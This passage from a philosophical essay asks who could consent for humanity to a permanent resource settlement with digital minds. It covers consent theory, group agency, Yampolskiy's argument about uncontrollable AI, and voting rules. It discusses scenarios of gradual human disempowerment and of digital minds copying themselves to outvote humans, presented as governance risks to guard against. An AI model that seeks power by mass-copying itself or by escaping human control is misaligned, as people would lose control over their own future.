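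They don't discuss whether humanity could consent to a settlement, but their argument applies fairly clearly. A settlement with no end date is a policy that no later government can reverse. In the good future they describe, humans and AIs live under many layers of government. Wider layers require less, and the widest has only some basic rules for keeping the peace. They would give legal rights and duties to AIs that have their own goals, so that these AIs could make contracts and be held responsible for harm, but would limit their voting power. Humans and digital minds would then make millions of separate agreements, each binding only the parties to it, so the question of who can consent for everyone would arise much less often.

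This approach also treats shares of resources differently: the example settlement fixes humanity's portion forever, while Goldstein and Salib would distribute property in space and let trade rearrange it, as it did with the early fortunes in oil and steel. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse have objected that trade might stop. If both sides always want more resources, value each extra unit as much as the last and don't mind waiting, then any gain for one is a loss for the other, and the first division is final. Goldstein and Salib reply that the parties can still specialize. One civilization might improve engines while another improved computers, and both would benefit, because the universe's expansion puts more of it out of reach every year. I think that is a fair reply about efficiency, but it doesn't guarantee humans a share. People who start with little and have nothing to sell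 could still end up with less than 0.01%.

The harder problem is that digital minds have to trust these provisional policies. They might accept less today in return for a promise of safety, but a promise that the next parliament can break isn't worth much to them. Goldstein and Salib rely on this point elsewhere in the paper, where they borrow the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's explanation of why rich elites extended the vote to the poor. A promise to tax the rich would not have satisfied the poor, who expected the rich to drop it once the threat of revolution had passed. Giving them the vote was more convincing because it was hard to take back. So although democracies correct mistakes by changing their decisions, they also need some commitments that are hard to reverse if others are to trust their promises.

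Goldstein and Salib would say that a liberal state can do both. Contracts, legislation and constitutional rules bind for different lengths of time. Goldstein and Salib would entrench some protections against AI voters in a constitution. This is probably right for modest promises. A digital mind with a constitutional right to its property would be about as secure as a human minority is now, which is quite secure in some countries and not at all in others. It isn't clear that digital minds that feared deletion would find this good enough.

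Elected governments must also remain accountable to their voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, warns that a state funded by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to care what its citizens want. Goldstein and Salib reply that the comparison with oil-rich autocracies is mistaken, because those states own the oil and need few people to sell it. They argue that if citizens own the AI systems, the government still depends on them for taxes, and that even if a single company owned everything, a majority could vote to tax it. That last argument assumes the company's owners could not stop the vote or ignore the result, but in oil states the people who control the oil tend to decide the laws.

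### The dispute over a long reflection

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), propose a "long reflection", a period, perhaps of centuries, when humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good future would be before it does anything irreversible. If humanity adopted the idea, it would presumably put off any lasting settlement with digital minds until the reflection was over.

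Goldstein and Salib suspect that the long reflection sounds liberal but would be illiberal in practice. Free markets produce growth, and growth transforms society. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 350 times as large in 200 years. A society that spent those 200 years preparing for radical change would have to prevent it in the meantime, possibly by banning AI development and the settlement of space. If the long reflection only means that people keep arguing about what is valuable, it is nothing new, because liberal societies have done this for centuries. A superintelligent AI could instead do the reflecting, completing millions of years of thought in an hour. Society would then have to obey its conclusions, which is illiberal, or the AI would have to try to persuade people, as anyone else would, and it might fail.

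Defenders of the long reflection can reasonably reply that the growth argument works only if the reflection has to stop change in general, whereas MacAskill's examples of what to postpone are locking in values and spreading to other stars. A country could grow at 3% a year for a long time without spreading to other stars, though not for thousands of years, because one planet has limited energy and material.

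States have also agreed to postpone decisions without becoming illiberal. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze territorial claims, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any nation to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies. Democracies ratified both through their ordinary procedures. Any state can leave the space treaty on a year's notice, and a pause that voters can end in this way is itself a provisional policy.

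The argument from correcting mistakes counts against Goldstein and Salib's own plan for space. They would allow first-come ownership, but voters on Earth could do little to tax or regulate owners who had left for another galaxy.

A defender of this view can accept the liberal version of an AI that reflects on humanity's behalf, in which the AI makes its case and people decide. Because the decision is theirs, they may remain unconvinced.

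The objection seems strong against a centuries-long halt that no electorate could lift, especially as somebody would have to enforce it on countries that wanted to go ahead. It is much weaker against postponing a few irreversible acts, such as signing the example settlement. Defenders of the long reflection would want to delay the settlement, and Goldstein and Salib would want it to be revisable, so both have reason to reject it in its present form.

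### People who did not choose their governments

If governments consent for their citizens, it matters how those governments came to power. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), published by the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, classifies countries from the judgments of more than 4,000 experts. It counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 6 billion people, 74% of the world's population, lived in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Only 7% lived in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also restrain the executive effectively. Our World in Data, a site that presents research to the public, puts the number of people with democratic rights at 2.2 billion, down from 3.9 billion in 2016.

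The 74% figure depends partly on how one defines autocracy. Many of these autocracies hold elections, but not ones free or fair enough to count as democratic. V-Dem puts India in this group, which many Indians would dispute. If India counted as a democracy, well over half of humanity would still live under autocracy.

The Vienna Convention does not distinguish between elected and unelected governments, so a dictator's signature on a settlement would bind his state as firmly as a parliament's vote. Such a signature might also be cheaper to obtain. Goldstein and Salib draw on selectorate theory, which holds that a leader who depends on millions of voters stays in power best by providing things that benefit everybody, while one who depends on a few generals and officials can keep them loyal with private rewards. They use the theory to defend democracy, but it also suggests that digital minds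 might win an autocracy's consent by enriching only the ruler and his supporters, whatever happened to the rest of the country.

Defenders of consent by states can point out that autocracies often sign treaties and few people mind. Every member of the United Nations has joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and hardly anyone objects that it applies in countries where nobody voted for the government. But this is because the protocol is good for nearly everyone, which is an instrumentalist reason to accept it. A bargain that permanently divides resources is not so obviously good for everyone.

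Another option is for democracies to go first. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) favour a coalition of democracies and suggest safeguards in case an AGI project turns into a world government. The coalition's rules would be temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate them after a set number of years. Each country would have a fixed number of votes, so that none could gain power by multiplying its population, digital or human. Countries outside would get large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition would respect their sovereignty. The time limit would improve on the example settlement, but people outside the coalition would still not have authorized its terms.

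Even if every government were elected, states that refused to sign would pose a problem. Under the Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state accepts them in writing. Treaties are fair largely because a country that dislikes the terms can stay out and carry on as before. A settlement that divided all reachable resources would remove that option. If Brazil refused to sign and everyone else went ahead, Brazilians would have no legal duty to respect the division, but treaty bots would still keep them from the other 99.99%. But if the settlement needed every state's agreement, any one government could block it or demand a large payment for its signature.

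### Who is deciding now

States already decide whether the law treats an AI system as a person, which is an important preliminary question. In *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), the Singapore law professor Simon Chesterman explains that states can grant or withhold legal personality as they choose. They have granted it to corporations, to temples in India and to a river in New Zealand. They could grant it to AI systems but are not obliged to, and Chesterman thinks that at present they shouldn't. One future option he lists is a law that reserves personality for humans and their institutions.

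Some American states have already passed laws of this kind. Idaho barred personhood for AI in 2022, along with animals and "environmental elements", and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids any government body in the state to recognize the personhood of AI, plants, bodies of water, the weather or astronomical objects. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from marrying or owning property. These laws do not bind the federal government, which makes treaties, and any later legislature can repeal them. They are provisional in the way Goldstein and Salib recommend, but the states made them without any process for finding out whether the excluded entities had interests.

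Larger governments have concentrated on safety. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026). *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

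Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, and the next exchange is due by November. Together, the two governments rule about a fifth of the world's people, and only the American one had to win a competitive election. As of early October 2026, neither the accord nor the reported agenda of the dialogue covers what humans and digital minds might owe each other.

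Developers mostly say that the decision should not be theirs. In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, and admitted that they did not yet know how to arrange this. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that it was not trying to settle the long-term relationship between humans and AIs, which it hoped wiser and more pluralistic institutions would work out over time. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants to prevent the question from arising. In *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person* (2025), he argues that companies should not build systems that seem conscious, partly because people would then campaign for the systems' rights.

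All three companies nevertheless decide how to train their models. If any of those models or their successors turn out to be digital minds, that training will have strongly influenced what those minds ask for in a settlement and how hard they bargain.

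## The view that nobody can consent for humanity

Perhaps no convention, government or company could accept a settlement on humanity's behalf, however carefully it acted. Some people think this because they believe only individuals can consent. Others think humanity is too disorganized to decide anything as a body, or that humans know too little about digital minds to give informed consent. These arguments are independent, so anyone who defends a settlement by appeal to consent has to answer all three.

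### Consent belongs to individuals

John Locke tried to base government on individual consent, and the difficulties he met still shape the debate. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argues that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody may rule a person who has not agreed to it. Once people agree to form a community, he argues, the majority can act for it, because a community that needed unanimity could never act. But the majority's power comes from each member's own decision to join.

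Most people have never expressly agreed to obey a government. Locke argues that they consent tacitly, through their conduct. He says that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or even travels on its roads has agreed to obey its government for as long as he does so. This consent doesn't make anyone a permanent member of the society, and a landowner who gives up his land is free to leave. Nobody could leave a settlement that covered all the resources within reach, so tacit consent of this kind would hardly justify one.

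David Hume thought that tacit consent did not justify even ordinary governments. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he argues that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about staying in his country. Hume compares the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. He thinks the peasant no more consents to his government by staying in the country than the man accepts the captain as his master by staying aboard.

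A. John Simmons set out the conditions under which silence counts as consent. In his example, the chairman of a board announces a compulsory meeting, asks for objections and hears none. The members have consented, because they knew he wanted their agreement, they had a reasonable time to object and knew when it ended, and objecting was easy and would have done them little harm. Living in a country meets few of these conditions. No official asks residents at any particular moment whether they accept the government, and the main way to refuse is to emigrate.

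A modern argument similar to Locke's is that customers decide which technologies society accepts, so using a chatbot would be a kind of consent to AI development. In an early 2026 *Crossed Wires* column for Daily Maverick, Steven Boykey Sidley argues that markets can't settle this. He says governments can step in against poisons or child labour because those harms are fairly easy to measure, but nobody can trace a shift in a person's opinions back to the AI system that nudged her. He quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris's complaint that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent".

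Chatbot use also fails Simmons's conditions. Someone who opens a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet agrees to the company's terms of service. The company has not asked her whether it should build more powerful systems, and it will go on building them if she closes her account. Refusing to use the chatbot may also have serious consequences for her if her employer expects her to use it. Far more American adults use chatbots than the 5% who backed unregulated development in the Future of Life Institute's poll, so many users evidently don't support it. Paying customers may share some responsibility for what their money funds, but that gives the company no authority over people who have never used the product.

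Without tacit consent, an individualist needs everyone's express consent. If one person in ten thousand refused, any of the 800,000 dissenters could demand something in return for agreeing. Medicine can allow individual vetoes because a refusal mainly affects the person who refuses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one patient can overrule any number of expert physicians about her own treatment. A person who vetoed a settlement would also be deciding for everyone else. *Informed Consent Out of Context*, an article on business ethics, argues that informed consent does not suit a company's dealings with groups, partly because of the veto and partly because nobody can identify the affected groups precisely enough. Its most important objection is that informed consent focuses on whether the public accepts a finished proposal, when people should also help develop the alternatives.

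There are many possible rules between unanimity and a bare majority. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study rules for turning individual attitudes into what they call collective consent. Each voter rates all the options and marks the ones she finds acceptable. In their view, society should withhold consent from an option if too few people accept it, if it burdens a minority disproportionately, or if another option is clearly better. To protect minorities, they give each group a power to block options in proportion to its size. For example, if a third of humanity finds the same three of ten possible settlements unacceptable and prefers each of the other seven to them, that third can block all three, whatever everyone else wants.

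The rule is attractive, but it gives much less protection in the situation humanity is most likely to face. If the only choice is between one settlement and none, a group needs more than half the population to block it, so the rule protects minorities no better than a majority vote. A lone objector cannot block anything unless there are more options than people. Dong and colleagues also say that readers can substitute "approval" for "consent" without misunderstanding the paper. An individualist would see this as a concession, because a dissenter whose society approves of a settlement has still not agreed to it.

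### Humanity is not an agent

Individualists have to explain why corporate consent seems to work elsewhere. A company can agree to a merger even if some shareholders vote against it, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the agreement invalid. But it isn't clear that humanity can act as a single body the way a company can.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out what it takes for a group to be an agent. An agent represents how things are, has aims, and can act to achieve them. Its attitudes must also be reasonably consistent with one another and responsive to evidence. A group is an agent if it meets these conditions as a group, usually because its members intend to act together and have a procedure for doing so.

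Science is where humanity comes closest to having shared beliefs. Government delegates approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, which produces something like an official human view of the climate. No similar body has tried to establish which digital minds would matter morally. Humanity also has some declared aims, such as the Sustainable Development Goals, which every member of the United Nations adopted in 2015 and which include ending extreme poverty by 2030. But governments set their budgets separately and have no agreed way to choose between goals that compete for the same money, so these aims arguably don't guide what humanity does.

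The eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization (WHO) announced in 1980, is the best evidence that humanity can act, but it shows only that humans can build organizations able to act worldwide. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War, but the WHO and national health services did the work, and each was already an organization that could make decisions.

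Consistency is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose three equal blocs make up humanity and vote on whether digital minds matter morally, whether humans should accept the settlement if digital minds do matter, and whether to accept it. Everyone agrees that humans should accept only if the first two answers are yes.

| | Do digital minds matter? | If so, should humans accept? | Accept the settlement? |
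|---|---|---|---|
| First bloc | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second bloc | Yes | No | No |
| Third bloc | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc is consistent, but the majority view contradicts itself. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent results if it allows voters any consistent opinions, treats all voters alike and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. Real groups avoid the contradiction by relaxing one of these conditions. For example, they might vote only on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, or vote only on the conclusion. The three blocs would accept the settlement under the first method and refuse it under the second. Companies have rules for who chooses the method, but humanity has none, so whoever chose it might also decide the result.

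The usual reply is that groups can become agents, as the American states did when they formed a federation, and humanity might do the same. Nothing in List and Pettit's conditions for group agency rules this out, so the argument shows only that humanity cannot consent yet. That still matters for a settlement, because digital minds would want a human party that could keep its promises. If a group of humans attacked a data centre the week after signing, someone would need to be able to stop them or answer for the attack. An organization able to do this for all of humanity would be close to a world government, which many people would oppose for reasons unrelated to digital minds.

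### Consent to the unpredictable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people could not validly consent to superintelligence even if everyone were asked. His premise that humans cannot predict exactly what a smarter system will do, even when they know its goals, comes from earlier work such as *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). In a 2013 blog post, he compared AI research with human cloning and with medical or psychological experiments that the law bans or restricts because they could harm their subjects.

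Roman Yampolskiy made this argument in a June 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. Fridman had observed that society accepts tens of thousands of road deaths a year in return for the benefits of cars. Yampolskiy answered that such a decision takes data. With AI, people might know that they stood to gain $10 trillion but not how many of them would die. Developers would then be experimenting on eight billion people who had not agreed to it and could not give informed consent even if they wanted to, because they do not understand what they would be agreeing to.

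Fridman replied that AI systems improve gradually, so people can study each one and anticipate at least the kinds of danger that the next will bring. Yampolskiy answered that developers find out what a model can do only after training it, and can test only for abilities they think of. He suggested that you might talk to a savant for an hour and never learn that she can multiply twenty-digit numbers in her head. He granted that Fridman would be right if developers could list a model's abilities accurately before training it.

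Yampolskiy's premise is easier to defend than his conclusion. A beginner playing chess against a strong computer cannot predict its moves, but she can be almost certain that she will lose. Consent usually depends on knowing outcomes of this kind, which people can often predict without predicting the steps. So his argument depends on the stronger claim that nobody can put limits on how badly things might go.

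A settlement is partly an attempt to limit what digital minds can do. Because courts enforce leases, landlords can rent flats to strangers whose behaviour they cannot predict. Similarly, if humans could verify that a settlement's enforcers worked as promised, they would not need to foresee everything digital minds might do. But if the enforcers were too complex for anyone to check, Yampolskiy's argument would apply to the settlement almost as strongly as to the technology.

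The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001) gives a reason not to set the standard for information too high. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, she argues that consent provides only limited justification, because a person always consents to something under a particular description and never to all its consequences. She thinks consent procedures exist to limit deception and coercion, and that they should let people control how much they are told and withdraw later. By this standard, ignorance about digital minds would not in itself make consent worthless. The example settlement would still fail, because it has no end date and gives nobody a way to withdraw.

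Research ethics also allows some experiments without consent. Since 1996, American rules have permitted certain emergency trials on unconscious patients, provided that the treatment might help them and that the researchers consult the local community first. In the mid-2000s, ambulance crews in several American cities gave a blood substitute called PolyHeme to badly injured people under these rules, and residents could wear a bracelet to refuse in advance. The trial was controversial, but it suggests that experimenting on people who cannot consent is not always wrong. Anyone citing it as a precedent for a settlement would have to find a comparable way for people to refuse in advance.

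Another way around public ignorance is to ask what people would decide if they were informed. The philosopher Philip Kitcher and the political scientist James Fishkin have both suggested that policy on some scientific questions should follow this imagined decision instead of an actual vote. Arnon Keren argues that they misunderstand the value of such a decision, which is at most evidence about which policy is best and gives nobody authority. His argument seems right for a settlement too. An AI system might accurately predict what an informed humanity would choose, but if the prediction counted as consent, humans would not need to decide anything.

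### Geoengineering and messages to the stars

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. One country could probably do it, and nobody could opt out of the effects. Wong (2015), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, observes that people often demand consent for geoengineering without examining what consent means. He considers explicit, implied and hypothetical consent. Explicit consent from everyone is a problem because it requires unanimity. Implied consent is also hard to find, since people who drive cars have not agreed to geoengineering by doing so. Hypothetical consent is the most promising, but it has the weakness that Keren identifies.

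The Oxford Principles, which British academics proposed in 2009, are the best-known rules for geoengineering research. The Breakthrough Institute's *Geoengineering Justice* reads them as suggesting prior informed consent from all affected communities, but under their weaker wording, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and "ideally" obtain their consent. In 2021 a Harvard team planned to test balloon equipment over northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region, objected that nobody had consulted it, and the flight didn't go ahead because the researchers were willing to listen. The next year an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone.

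In *Collective Informed Consent and Decision Power*, the philosopher Jukka Varelius defends a role for informed consent in group decisions against the objection that it brings a veto with it. He argues that groups can sometimes manage with vetoes, and that where they can't, they can keep the practice of informed consent but give it less power to block decisions. People would still receive honest information and a chance to answer, but if their answer no longer decides the matter, consent becomes hard to distinguish from consultation.

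Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, go further and argue that consent to solar geoengineering "is not absolute" and that other considerations can override it. This argument has some merit. If geoengineering could prevent flooding in a low-lying country, its citizens might reasonably ask why a rich country that had caused much of the warming should have a veto. But the argument would not help people who wanted to impose a settlement for their own benefit, because it rests on the harm that others would suffer without the intervention.

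Astronomers have prepared for a similar problem. If a signal from another civilization arrived, anyone with a large radio transmitter could answer it, and the answer would appear to come from Earth. Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), researchers should send no reply until consultations through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies have considered whether to answer and what to say. In its press release for the new text, the Academy describes a reply as a decision that belongs to all of humanity.

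It is still unclear how humanity would make the decision. The academy's committee on the search drafted protocols on replying in 1995, and the protocols went to the UN's space committee in 2000, according to *SETI post detection protocols progress towards a new version* (2025). The 2026 declaration still leaves the procedure for consultations to a separate agreement. It covers only astronomers who accept it, and a footnote excludes messages sent before a signal arrives. Astronomers at the Arecibo telescope sent such a message in 1974 without consulting the rest of humanity.

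The rule is still sensible. People who cannot agree on who may speak for Earth can at least agree that no single observatory may, and silence does little harm when the other party is many light years away. Digital minds, however, would already be on Earth, perhaps running banks and power grids, and failing to answer them would have consequences within weeks.

### Is a settlement therefore forbidden?

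Yampolskiy holds that nobody should build AI without proof that it can be controlled, according to *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, Taylor & Francis' announcement of his 2024 book. By the same reasoning, if nobody can consent for humanity, nobody may sign a settlement with digital minds.

People who refuse a settlement also decide for others, which is a problem for this view. Suppose 60% of the world's 8 billion people want to accept a settlement and 40% do not. Accepting it would impose the terms on 3.2 billion people who rejected them, but refusing it would leave 4.8 billion without an agreement they wanted. If nobody has the authority to accept a settlement for humanity, the same is true of refusing one.

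A defender of the prohibition can answer that failing to sign a settlement is different from imposing something on people. A neighbour who turns down a contract you hoped for has not wronged you. This is a good answer as long as nothing changes without a contract. It therefore works quite well against building superintelligent digital minds, because not building them leaves everybody roughly where they were. Some people would miss out on benefits they hoped for, such as cures for their diseases, but they had no right to have somebody else build the machines.

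The answer is much weaker once digital minds exist. Without a settlement, somebody would still control the data centres and own the factories, and police or machines would enforce that arrangement against people who had never accepted it. There would be no agreed protection for digital minds against deletion, or for humans against gradually losing power to them. A prohibition on settlements would preserve these conditions, to which nobody consented.

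People who refuse a settlement today can often accept one later, while a permanent settlement cannot be undone. This is a reason to prefer short-term agreements to long-term ones and to wait when waiting is safe, but not to refuse every settlement. Delay may also be irreversible if humans have less to bargain with each year.

### Justifications other than consent

If neither accepting nor refusing a settlement has humanity's consent, the choice between them has to rest on something else. Hume thought that people should obey governments because society could not survive otherwise. In *On the Source of the Authority of the State* (1978), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe similarly argues that authority can arise from the need to carry out a task that requires it. Preventing war between humans and digital minds looks like such a task.

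But necessity justifies only what the task requires. Peace might need rules against attack, some means of enforcing them and a way of settling disputes. It's much harder to see why it would need a permanent division of all the galaxies. Even if a settlement really has become necessary, the argument sounds worse from those who made it so, such as a company that built digital minds against public opposition.

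Fairness could also create a duty without consent. H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls held that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe their share of its burdens, whether or not they promised anything. Robert Nozick objected with the example of neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day. Even if you have enjoyed listening, he argued, you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes. The political theorist George Klosko replied that this objection works only against benefits people could do without, unlike national defence. Peace with digital minds is closer to national defence, so Klosko's reply could support a duty to help keep the peace, provided the burdens are fairly shared. But a person can accept that duty and still think that 0.01% is unfair.

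Pettit's own theory of freedom suggests instead giving people a continuing power to challenge the settlement. He thinks that people are unfree whenever someone could interfere with them at will, even if the interference never happens, and that they are protected by control that they share equally and can keep using. Any group of humans could then bring a complaint to a tribunal with the power to suspend or amend the terms. People would not need to have authorized the settlement at the start, and those born later would have the same power to challenge it as the signatories.

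It is doubtful whether this would work against much more capable minds. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of legitimate rule assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. In Pettit's theory, citizens must be able to tell when someone is interfering with them arbitrarily. Other theories that don't require consent have similar requirements. In Joseph Raz's version of the instrumentalist theory, people must be able to judge an authority's record. Fiduciary theories treat a government as a trustee for its people, who need not have chosen it but must be able to dismiss it.

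Rost tests the idea of a superintelligent system with limited powers to govern, and finds serious failures on four of six criteria. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, on limits to the system's role and on resilience under stress. He thinks the other two need new theory, because nobody has explained how citizens could assess reasons they cannot understand, or contest an agent that outperforms them at everything. Rost acknowledges that the test may seem rigged because its criteria come from democratic theory, but replies that existing institutions such as central banks pass some parts and fail others.

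The example settlement leaves humans to govern themselves on Earth, so the problems Rost describes would arise mainly with the treaty bots. He suggests using several AI systems that check one another and limiting them to areas where people can judge the results. Humans could judge fairly easily whether anyone had interfered with their elections, but they would find it much harder to check that they were receiving 0.01% of the resources in distant galaxies. They would probably need AI systems to do the measuring and argue the case, and some of those systems might be digital minds that have an interest in the other side winning.

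## Who would count as humanity in a vote

Even people who doubt that anyone can consent for humanity might want a vote on the settlement, since the terms would otherwise depend on whoever held the most power. But the same opinions could produce a yes or a no, depending on who could vote and how the votes were counted.

### The boundary problem

Political theorists call the question of who belongs to the voting group the "boundary problem". A vote can't settle it, because someone would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost completely ignored it. Frederick Whelan, whose 1983 article gave the problem its name, concluded that democratic theory could not solve it. He thought admitting this might moderate some of the claims people make for democracy.

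The problem comes up in real disputes, as Arrhenius shows in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. In 1998 voters in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement in separate referendums, while the British government acted for people in Great Britain. A unionist, who wants Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, might have preferred a vote of the whole kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist, who could be just as sincere a democrat, would think those boundaries arbitrary.

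Arrhenius is less pessimistic than Whelan and Dahl. He points out that "democracy" can mean a method of making decisions or an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power. The method can't be used until there is a list of voters, but the ideal can help decide who should be on it. This doesn't settle the dispute, since people hold different ideals, but it gives them a basis for argument other than existing borders.

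### Everyone affected, or everyone subjected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is circular if it means only the people the decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who can vote. He concluded that everyone whom any possible outcome might affect should have a vote, which in practice means nearly everyone on nearly every question. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading but objects that it makes the principle useless for setting the boundaries of an electorate. That objection matters less here, because a settlement would affect everyone.

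The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone who must live under the rules. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that a state must democratically justify its use of force to everyone it uses force against. Border controls use force against foreigners as well as citizens, so foreigners should have a say in them. He concludes that the *demos*, the people entitled to rule themselves, has no natural boundary. Abizadeh (2012), in *On the Demos and its Kin*, adds that theorists who look for a people that existed before politics end up relying on shared culture and then, because cultures have no clear boundaries, on shared ancestry.

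If he is right, "humanity" is not a natural electorate either. Treaty bots would use force against digital minds as well as humans, so both would be owed a say. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius 2024) finds serious difficulties even in the best version of the all-subjected principle, and suggests treating it as part of the all-affected principle. Under either principle, digital minds with interests would be hard to leave out.

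In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini describes a third, less popular answer, the affinity principle, which gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties. It seems the most likely of the three to support an all-human electorate. But Shulman and Bostrom observe that people may have closer ties to digital minds that work as their advisers and assistants than to human strangers on the other side of the world. Someone who wants only humans to vote may have to argue that being human is itself the qualification, and then explain how this differs from older claims that only one race or sex should vote.

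### Children, people under censorship and digital minds

The United Nations' 2024 projections put the world's population in 2026 at about 8.3 billion, of whom roughly 2.4 billion are under 18 and 5.9 billion are adults. Children are affected by the settlement and subject to it, so both principles give them a claim. The usual reason for excluding them is that they lack the competence to vote, and age is a rough measure of that competence. Arrhenius mentions proxies as one way to represent them. If parents cast an extra vote for each child, as the demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986, countries with young populations, mostly in Africa, would gain a lot of voting weight.

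Age would be a useless measure of competence for digital minds. One could be fully competent a minute after it starts running, and one that thought a thousand times faster than a person would live through 18 subjective years in less than a week. Some other test would have to replace age, and its designers would have to explain why adult humans needn't take it.

People under censorship have the same claim to a vote as anyone else, but a ballot may not be enough. Abizadeh holds that people must actually take part as free equals who can reason together in public, even if a reasonable person would accept the rules. A citizen who has read only her government's account of the settlement, and who fears the police if she criticizes it, can vote without taking part in this way. Excluding her would be worse, because she would lose her vote as a result of her government's censorship. Excluding everyone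 in her position could also leave out much of humanity, since most people live in autocracies, though some of these censor much more than others. A better remedy might be to require a sustained period of open debate and outside observation before the vote, and to report the results by country so that suspicious ones stand out. Governments that refuse these conditions could still prevent a valid world vote, whatever the rules on eligibility.

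Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle* that a person's vote should count for more the more a decision affects her interests. On this view, if a digital mind had a thousand times as much at stake as a human, 5.9 million such minds would have as much voting weight as all the adults on Earth. Humans could answer that they might lose their homes, political freedom or lives, which is a larger stake than a chance to grow richer. But this requires comparing the interests of very different kinds of mind. There is no agreed method for doing that, so whoever chose one would largely decide the vote.

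### One electorate or two

In a common electorate, humans and digital minds would vote together and the majority would bind both. With one vote each and everyone voting, it would take just over 5.9 billion digital votes to defeat a unanimous humanity. Humans would be divided, so fewer would be needed in practice. If 60% of humans opposed the settlement and 40% supported it, about 1.2 billion copies voting yes could overturn the result. If humans split 52 to 48, about 240 million copies would be enough.

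Copying makes these numbers easy to reach. A million minds that doubled every month would outnumber human adults in the thirteenth month. If running a mind long enough to vote cost a dollar, 1.2 billion votes would cost less than a tenth of what candidates, parties and outside groups spent on the 2024 US federal elections. The dollar figure is only an illustration, but the cost would probably fall over time. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies will have to regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote.

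Goldstein and Salib warn that whoever could afford the most computing power could in effect buy the election, and they suggest several remedies.

One option is to deny the vote to AI systems designed to do a particular person's bidding, since their votes would only duplicate that person's. This is sensible but easy to evade. A company could gain a million votes by training a million minds that took no orders from anybody but sincerely favoured its preferred terms.

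Limits on reproduction deal with this better, particularly if the electoral roll closes before anyone knows there will be a vote. Goldstein and Salib also consider requiring some random variation in the political views of new minds. These measures all require somebody to know which minds exist, which could mean inspecting privately owned computers.

Shulman and Bostrom propose that anyone who copies herself should share her one vote with the copies. If a mind made 999 copies, it and each copy would have a thousandth of a vote, so copying would add no voting power. They test such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, most societies would surely adopt a similar rule. The rule works less well for copies that have lived apart for twenty years and disagree widely, because they are more like siblings than duplicates.

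Another remedy is to cap the total weight of digital votes. With a cap of 10%, each of 59 billion digital minds would have about a ninetieth of a human vote. The table shows the share of human votes needed for a simple majority when all digital minds vote the same way.

| Digital share of all votes | Human support needed if digital minds all vote yes | Human support needed if digital minds all vote no |
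|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| 25% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 40% | 16.7% | 83.3% |

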